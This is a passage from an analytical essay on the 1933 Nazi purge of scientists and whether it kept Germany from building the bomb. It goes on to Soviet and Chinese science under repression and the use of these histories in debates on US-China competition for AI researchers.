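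Logan's best evidence comes from the reactor work. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first chain reaction in December 1942 with 6 tons of uranium metal, for no more than a million dollars. The Germans had about 7.5 tons then, but split it between competing groups. Fermi also needed a lot of pure graphite, so uranium was not the only obstacle. Still, a lack of American-scale industry cannot fully explain Germany's failure to build an experimental reactor. Walker himself notes that Heisenberg's insistence on one design type may have delayed the German work, which gives some support to Goudsmit's complaint about hero worship.

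In the same set of letters, the physicist Helmut Rechenberg made the opposite objection, that there had been no weapons programme at all. He found that only one of about 150 reports written up to February 1942 dealt explicitly with uranium as an explosive, and that the design it described would have worked badly.

### How much the German team understood

In 1945 British intelligence secretly recorded ten captured German scientists at Farm Hall, a house in England. Walker dismissed the recordings as irrelevant in his 1991 reply to Logan, partly because the government had not released them. The government released the transcripts in 1992. They showed that Heisenberg and his colleagues were badly confused about how the Hiroshima bomb worked, which Walker attributed to a temporary lapse by Heisenberg.

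Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) disagree, arguing in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* that the Germans never reached the understanding that Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham, set out in a memorandum in the spring of 1940. Frisch and Peierls had calculated that a few pounds or less of pure uranium-235 would explode if fast neutrons drove the reaction. The figure was too low, but it turned the bomb from a remote possibility into a practical project. Reed (2025), in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, also rejects Walker's suggestion that the Allies understood bomb physics little better than the Germans did in mid-1942. By then, British and American committees had examined critical mass, triggering and premature detonation.

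Walker seems right that the Germans grasped the principle, though his critics also seem right that the Germans had not done the detailed work. This gap matters for judging the purge because two émigrés wrote the document that the Germans lacked. Popp and colleagues think Germany could not have built a uranium bomb. They give it only a minor chance of producing a few plutonium bombs by 1944, even if it had begun an aggressive programme by about the middle of 1940.

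The strongest argument that the purge kept Germany from building the bomb is that, had Frisch and Peierls been working in Germany, the army might have received a convincing proposal in time. But the proposal would have arrived as German troops were overrunning France, when the army saw least need for a weapon that was years away. The argument also assumes that the two men would have worked for Hitler.

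### What the émigrés did for the Allies

The Frisch–Peierls memorandum led the British government to set up the MAUD committee, whose 1941 report helped persuade the Americans that a bomb was feasible. Other refugees held central positions in the Manhattan Project.

| Scientist | Situation in 1933 | Contribution to the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Otto Frisch | Lost his post in Hamburg | Memorandum with Peierls; experiments on critical mass at Los Alamos |
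| Rudolf Peierls | Abroad on a fellowship, did not return | Memorandum with Frisch; theory of implosion |
| Leo Szilard | Lecturer in Berlin, fled | Idea of the chain reaction; lobbying; early reactor work with Fermi |
| Eugene Wigner | Divided his time between Berlin and Princeton | Design of the plutonium reactors at Hanford |
| Hans Bethe | Lost his post in Tübingen | Head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos |
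| Edward Teller | Assistant in Göttingen, left | Early work on implosion and the hydrogen bomb |
| John von Neumann | Divided his time between Berlin and Princeton | Design of the explosive charges for implosion |

Implosion means squeezing plutonium with conventional explosives until it detonates, and the Nagasaki bomb used it.

Germany might have lost some of these people anyway. Wigner and von Neumann had held part-time posts at Princeton since 1930. Fermi, as important as any of them, came from Fascist Italy, where new racial laws threatened his Jewish wife. The physicist Max Dresden pointed out in another of the 1991 letters that American physics was already strong by the mid-1930s, though he added that a large influx of foreigners had helped make it so.

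The Manhattan Project then needed industry on a scale that no group of theorists could supply. According to Popp and colleagues, it cost $2 billion and its workforce peaked at about 125,000. Germany spent roughly 10 million marks on its uranium research, or $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate. A single enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used electricity worth nearly twice that much.

The effects of money and émigrés are hard to separate because the émigrés helped persuade governments to spend the money. Szilard drafted the 1939 letter in which Einstein warned President Roosevelt of the danger of a German bomb. The refugees probably hastened the American bomb. Without them, the United States would still have had the factories and many able physicists, but it might well have started later.

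### Rockets, jets and nerve agents

Germany could still innovate after the purge, as its other weapons show. It put the first ballistic missile, the V-2, and the first operational jet fighter into service in 1944. Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at IG Farben, discovered the nerve agent tabun in 1936, and Germany later made about 12,000 tons of it. The Allies had nothing comparable and learned of tabun only at the end of the war. German universities had lost nearly the same share of their chemists as of their physicists.

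These successes depended less on the people Germany had dismissed. Schrader worked in industry, where the civil service law did not apply. Popp and colleagues describe the V-2 as a step-by-step improvement of a known technology, whereas the uranium project had to master a new source of energy. Germany could therefore still excel in engineering and industrial chemistry after driving out many of its best theorists.

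The V-2 also weakens the claim that Germany was too poor to build a bomb. It cost 2 billion marks, or about $800 million. Because the German economy was less than half the size of the American one, this was a similar burden to the Manhattan Project. The American plutonium works at Hanford cost about $390 million, half as much as the V-2. Germany could perhaps have found the money, but it might still have lacked the materials and skilled workers during a bombing campaign. The rockets depended on some 60,000 prisoners and forced labourers, a third of whom died.

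Logan attributed Germany's success with rockets and jets to the autonomy the air force gave its researchers. But the V-2 was an army project, and Erich Schumann, a convinced Nazi who was research chief at Army Ordnance, sponsored both it and the early uranium work. Political control alone therefore cannot explain why the V-2 received enormous resources and the uranium project did not.

### The race against an unknown opponent

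The Allies knew little of this, and Logan reports that Wigner and Bethe thought Germany could be stockpiling bombs by the end of 1943. Refugees knew how good their former colleagues were, and German scientists had discovered fission and had a head start. According to Reed, Walker's core argument is that the German project mattered chiefly because fear of it drove the Allies on.

Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues write in *Book Review Roundtable* that the Americans could be confident Germany was not building a bomb only once their armies had reached its scientists and laboratories. Until then, General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, repeatedly played down signs that the German effort was small. His caution made sense, because missing a real German bomb could have been catastrophic, while overestimating the threat would do comparatively little harm. The Allies sent commandos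 and 140 bombers against the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany's heavy water, and American scientists drew up a plan to kidnap Heisenberg.

After the Alsos mission established that the Germans were far behind, the Americans continued their project, increasingly with the Soviet Union in mind. Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, ten weeks before the first American test, so the bomb that the émigrés helped build played no part in its defeat.

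## Comparison with other states, and the argument about China and AI

The Soviet Union is a test of whether Germany's experience was typical. Stalin's police arrested many scientists and engineers, yet the country tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and launched the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, in 1957.

### Terror and money in Soviet science

The Bolsheviks courted scientists in the 1920s, but the Communist Party imposed strict political controls on them around 1930 (Holloway 2017, *Science, Technology, Modernity*). The historian Loren Graham estimates that the police eventually arrested about half of the engineers working in the late 1920s. The Academy of Sciences purged 648 of its staff in 1928 alone (Graham 2017, *Science Under Stalin*). In 1937 and 1938 the police arrested more than 100 physicists in Leningrad, according to the New Statesman (2016). That is about twice the number of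 university physicists dismissed in all of Germany, which Waldinger puts at 51, although the Leningrad figure may be based on a looser definition of physicist.

Many of the victims kept working. Sergei Korolev, who later ran the space programme, and the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev both spent years in special prison laboratories. Soviet scientists won ten Nobel Prizes, and three of the winners were physicists whom the police had arrested at some point.

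Graham's explanation, in a book discussed in MIT Technology Review's *Peering in at Soviet Science*, is that the Soviet Union funded science more generously, relative to its resources, than any other country in history. He concludes that for scientific results, "the support counted for more than the repression". This is a judgement about the net effect, so the repression could still have done a lot of harm.

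The Soviet Union clearly handicapped itself in genetics. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who believed that plants could inherit acquired characteristics, won Stalin's backing, and his leading opponent, Nikolai Vavilov, died in prison. *"Ideologically Correct" Science* (Gordin, Grunden and colleagues, 2003) reports that the government banned almost all genetics research in 1948 and restored the field only in 1965. Physics escaped because the state needed nuclear weapons. The party denounced relativity and quantum mechanics as "idealistic", but physicists used both to build the bomb, as Time's *Foreign News* reported.

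The Soviet bomb is weaker evidence of Soviet scientific strength than it looks. Spies, including the German émigré Klaus Fuchs, had passed on American designs, and hundreds of German scientists worked on the Soviet nuclear programme, many under compulsion, according to Rehman (2025) in *The Battle for Brilliant Minds*. Soviet Nobel Prizes in theoretical physics are stronger evidence of that strength.

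Soviet science did much worse commercially. Graham points out that Russians shared the Nobel Prize for the laser, yet Russia sells hardly any lasers, and that it has less than 1 percent of the commercial market in space telecommunications. This may have had more to do with central planning than with the arrests.

The Soviet government also treated the scientists it distrusted differently than Hitler did. Lenin tolerated "bourgeois specialists", experts trained under the tsars, because he needed them. Stalin turned on them between 1928 and 1931, but many later returned to prominent positions. Gordin and colleagues note that even in the 1950s, scientists outside the party held most of the senior administrative posts in research. Soviet physicists could often survive by conforming, an option Jewish physicists in Germany did not have. The Soviet Union also kept its scientists from leaving, so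 its rivals gained little from their persecution until the state collapsed. Graham calls the brain drain after the collapse "enormous" in Realnoe Vremya's *Loren Gharam*.

### Mao's China and Qian Xuesen

China under Mao Zedong fits the self-handicap argument better. Gordin and colleagues write that perhaps no modern state has persecuted its scientists so ruthlessly and so often. During the Cultural Revolution, from 1966 to 1976, the radical Red Guards stopped nearly all research, and dozens of prominent scientists died. Most universities closed until about 1971. They then selected students by political criteria, many with only a junior high school education, and had to retrain them years later.

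Gordin and colleagues also think Nazi science policy failed most at training scientists, because politicised schooling and the war cost Germany a generation of them. Waldinger similarly found that the purge harmed students more than the professors who stayed. Stalin's government, by contrast, trained many new scientists while it was arresting existing ones. Whether a government keeps its universities working may therefore predict the long-term damage to science better than how many scientists it persecutes.

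China's missile programme benefited from an American purge. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket expert at the California Institute of Technology, had advised the American military and interrogated German rocket scientists at the end of the war. During the anti-communist scare of the early Cold War, officials accused him of disloyalty. He faced a deportation hearing in Los Angeles in 1950, left in 1955, and went on to lead China's missile and space programmes. Rehman quotes Dan Kimball, a former Secretary of the Navy, who called the deportation "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Yu (2023), in *Beijing briefing*, presents the case as an early example of Chinese "brain gain".

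Democracies can evidently drive out talent too. But China probably gained much more from Qian's move than the United States lost, because China had very few rocket engineers, while the United States had plenty of others and landed men on the Moon in 1969. Still, one career cannot show how long China would have taken to develop rockets without him.

Gordin and colleagues conclude that no ideology, including liberal democracy, has proved better than the others at driving science. Their survey runs from the French Revolution to Mao, covering this range at the expense of depth, and does not measure scientific output. It is enough to reject the claim that repression always cripples science, but it cannot establish how much harm repression usually does. Because Walker co-wrote it, the survey is also not an independent check on his account of Germany.

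### Innovation in authoritarian China

The political scientist Samuel Huntington described a "king's dilemma" in which the censorship and repression that keep an authoritarian ruler in power also stifle innovation, while the openness that innovation needs threatens the ruler. In her book *Autocracy 2.0* (2025), Jennifer Lind of Dartmouth College argues that China got around this dilemma through what she calls "smart authoritarianism". *How China achieved innovation without freedom* (Lind, 2025) describes a government that relies on subtle censorship and digital surveillance more than open violence, and gives universities and private firms some autonomy. China now ranks tenth in the Global Innovation Index, ahead of Japan, Germany and France.

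Lind does not think that autocracies innovate better than democracies. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Rise of 'Smart Authoritarianism' in China*, that an autocratic government knowingly sacrifices some growth for control. China's crackdown on technology companies, which began in 2020, destroyed a great deal of wealth, and the government has eased it since 2023. She argues that a country can handicap itself and still be a dangerous rival, as the Soviet Union was with a middle-income economy at best.

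Bequelin (2026), in *The Perfect Dictatorship?*, doubts that repression contributed to China's rise. He credits that rise largely to good timing, a huge home market and an entrepreneurial diaspora, and notes that Taiwan and South Korea modernised in similar ways. He also questions whether "low-intensity repression" describes a state whose crackdown in Xinjiang may, according to the United Nations, have amounted to crimes against humanity. Lind acknowledges that under Xi Jinping, the concern with security has begun to stifle innovation.

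*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best statistical evidence that repression can help some research. It combines records of local unrest in China with data on police purchases of facial-recognition AI and the software that its makers registered. Local police bought more of the technology after unrest. Firms that won their first police contract in a place with above-average unrest in the previous quarter were, within two years, producing about ten more software products than would otherwise be expected, an increase of 48.6 percent. Some of the new software was for commercial customers, and the firms became about three times as likely to start exporting.

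Local unrest might be more common in places with booming technology firms, so Beraja and colleagues also used the weather to predict unrest and got similar results. They found no sign that firms without contracts suffered.

The study covers one branch of AI, for which a police state is an unusually good customer. It counts new products, which the researchers distinguish from major inventions, and they do not claim that repression is the main source of Chinese AI innovation. Their comparison of firms, like Waldinger's comparison of German departments, cannot detect harm that falls equally on everyone compared. If fear of the party made every Chinese firm less inventive, the firms with police contracts could still innovate more than the rest.

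### The purge in arguments about AI

One could argue from 1933 that China will handicap itself, so its rivals can develop AI more cautiously. Nobody who cites the purge seems to make this argument clearly. *The US-China Tech Wars*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, comes close to the first half, arguing that tight political controls have hampered China's recruitment of foreign scientists and will keep hampering its research. But it concludes that the United States should reform its immigration system, which is a way of competing harder.

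In any case, the German evidence only weakly supports the cautious conclusion. The decline Waldinger measured came through decades of weaker hiring, and the American gains in chemistry peaked in the 1950s. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), David Edelman, a former White House official, says estimates of the American lead in AI range from three to eighteen months. Evidence of a handicap that takes a generation to build is little help in deciding whether to delay a model by six months. A government would also have to know how far behind its rival was, which the Allies did not know about Germany until late in the war.

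The purge is used more directly in the argument for recruiting China's scientists. In The New Atlantis, Caleb Watney cites Waldinger's figure that the dismissed physicists received 64 percent of their field's citations, and says the émigrés made the Manhattan Project possible. He proposes a government department whose agents would seek out talented scientists abroad, offer them permanent residence, and receive bonuses if their recruits did well.

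Watney's evidence is weaker than he suggests. The 64 percent figure includes later recognition. He reports the 31 percent rise in patenting for American inventors in general, but it occurred only in the émigré chemists' fields.

The economics writer Noah Smith supports more immigration but doubts that it would weaken China. In *Can we actually "brain-drain" China?*, published in Noahpinion, he argues that China is too large to be weakened this way, with four times the American population and a faster-growing supply of doctorates in science and engineering. He thinks that emigration usually benefits both countries, because emigrants send ideas home and some return, but he considers Nazi Germany an exception. He cites research by Qingnan Xie and Richard Freeman showing that Chinese scientists abroad often write papers with colleagues in China and cite their work.

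Watney could reply that numbers matter less than they seem, since losing top scientists harmed German departments far more than losing ordinary ones. But Smith's point about contact is difficult to answer. The émigrés of the 1930s had strong reasons not to help Hitler, whereas a Chinese researcher in California may have no quarrel with former colleagues in Beijing. Investigating researchers to stop such contact can drive them back to China. Smith proposes offering asylum to scientists who want to escape political control, since defectors would be less likely to help the Chinese government. That would partly recreate the emigration of the 1930s, but only among scientists who feel threatened enough to defect.

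Others argue that the United States is now driving talent away. Bhardwaj, in *The US is squandering the one resource it needs*, blames visa restrictions and cuts to university funding, which have led some universities to admit fewer doctoral students. He does not mention the purge. An opinion column in the South China Morning Post calls the scientists leaving for China "refugees" and attributes their departure to American prosecutions. Rehman, who wants the United States to recruit its rivals' AI researchers aggressively, cites Qian's case as a warning against excluding them.

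Qian's case is the closer precedent. Most defendants under the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage, were of Chinese origin, although the American government has not dismissed a class of scholars for their ancestry. Only about a quarter of the programme's cases involved alleged spying or theft of secrets, according to reporting that Smith cites. In a survey of Chinese scientists in the United States, 42 percent said the programme and other FBI investigations had affected their plans to stay.

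### Where AI researchers work now

Most leading Chinese researchers who were already in the United States have nevertheless stayed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) started with 675 researchers who had papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere.

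Because the sample has only 100 people, the true share who stayed could be anywhere from about 79 to 92 percent from sampling error alone. A head count also understates the importance of the ten who went to China, who included Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. The sample provides little information about younger researchers, who were not yet publishing at the top conferences in 2019.

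Fewer of those younger researchers seem to be coming. A later study by the think tank Carnegie China found that China had overtaken the United States as a workplace for top AI researchers by 2025, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. Peking and Tsinghua universities topped the study's ranking of institutions (Stan 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*).

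| Year | Working in the United States | Working in China | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 59% | 11% | Sheehan and Zhuang |
| 2022 | 42% | 28% | Sheehan and Zhuang |
| 2022 | 46.4% | 27.1% | The Information |
| 2025 | 34.2% | 40.6% | The Information |

The two sets of figures differ slightly for 2022, so they do not form a single series, but both show the same trend. Counts based on conference papers also miss researchers at companies that publish little of their work.

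The high share who stayed is compatible with the falling American share, because more Chinese researchers now spend their whole careers at home. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) reports on a Hoover Institution and Stanford study which found that China now produces frontier-model researchers who never trained, worked or published abroad. The American problem therefore resembles the slow decline of the German departments, which failed to attract good successors, more than the sudden losses of 1933.

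Return migration adds to China's gains. *The returnees* (Liu 2026) describes a growing number of AI researchers going back. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a research brief from Stanford's SCCEI, reports that across the sciences, the quality of local collaborators' work, measured by citations, rose by about 8 percent in the year they worked with a returnee and by about 15 percent three years later. Waldinger found no comparable effect on the work of German scientists who lost eminent colleagues. Returnees may bring foreign methods and contacts that other good colleagues lack, but they may also choose collaborators who were already improving.

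China has had less success attracting foreigners, despite generous grants and a new visa for scientists. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). The same report says the Trump administration has made it harder for American companies to hire from abroad.

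### How China today differs from Germany in 1933

The Chinese government mostly demands obedience from its scientists and lets those who comply keep their jobs. After it blamed the astrophysicist Fang Lizhi for student unrest in the 1980s, it removed him from his university post but let him continue his research at an observatory, away from students, an option Born and Courant did not have. China also persecutes people for their ethnicity in Xinjiang, but there is no sign that Uyghurs held a share of AI posts close to the share Jewish scholars held in German physics. Political control may still make researchers avoid risky questions, and we could not detect that by counting dismissals.

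Germany pushed its scientists out, and its rivals could hire them. A government that restricts travel, as the Soviet Union did, denies its rivals that gain but isolates its own researchers. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) lists travel scrutiny, visa restrictions and security reviews among the pressures on AI staff who might move between the two countries. It quotes an analyst named Li, who expects elite researchers to keep moving but students and mid-career engineers to move less, reducing the practical knowledge that people carry between the two countries. There is little public evidence on how many researchers China prevents from leaving.

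AI also depends on scarce equipment more than 1930s physics did, so Waldinger's finding that losing staff hurt departments more than losing buildings may not apply to it. Training a leading AI model takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, and the United States restricts their sale to China. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, says the restrictions are slowing Chinese labs in the near term but also give China a strong reason to develop its own chips. If China falls behind for lack of chips, its rivals will have caused much of the handicap, so the self-handicap argument will not explain it.

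AI systems now do some research, so a country with enough chips can replace some of the research labour it loses, which no government could do in 1933. But losing skilled people could still set its research back where these systems are weak, perhaps more so if each person directs a growing amount of automated work.
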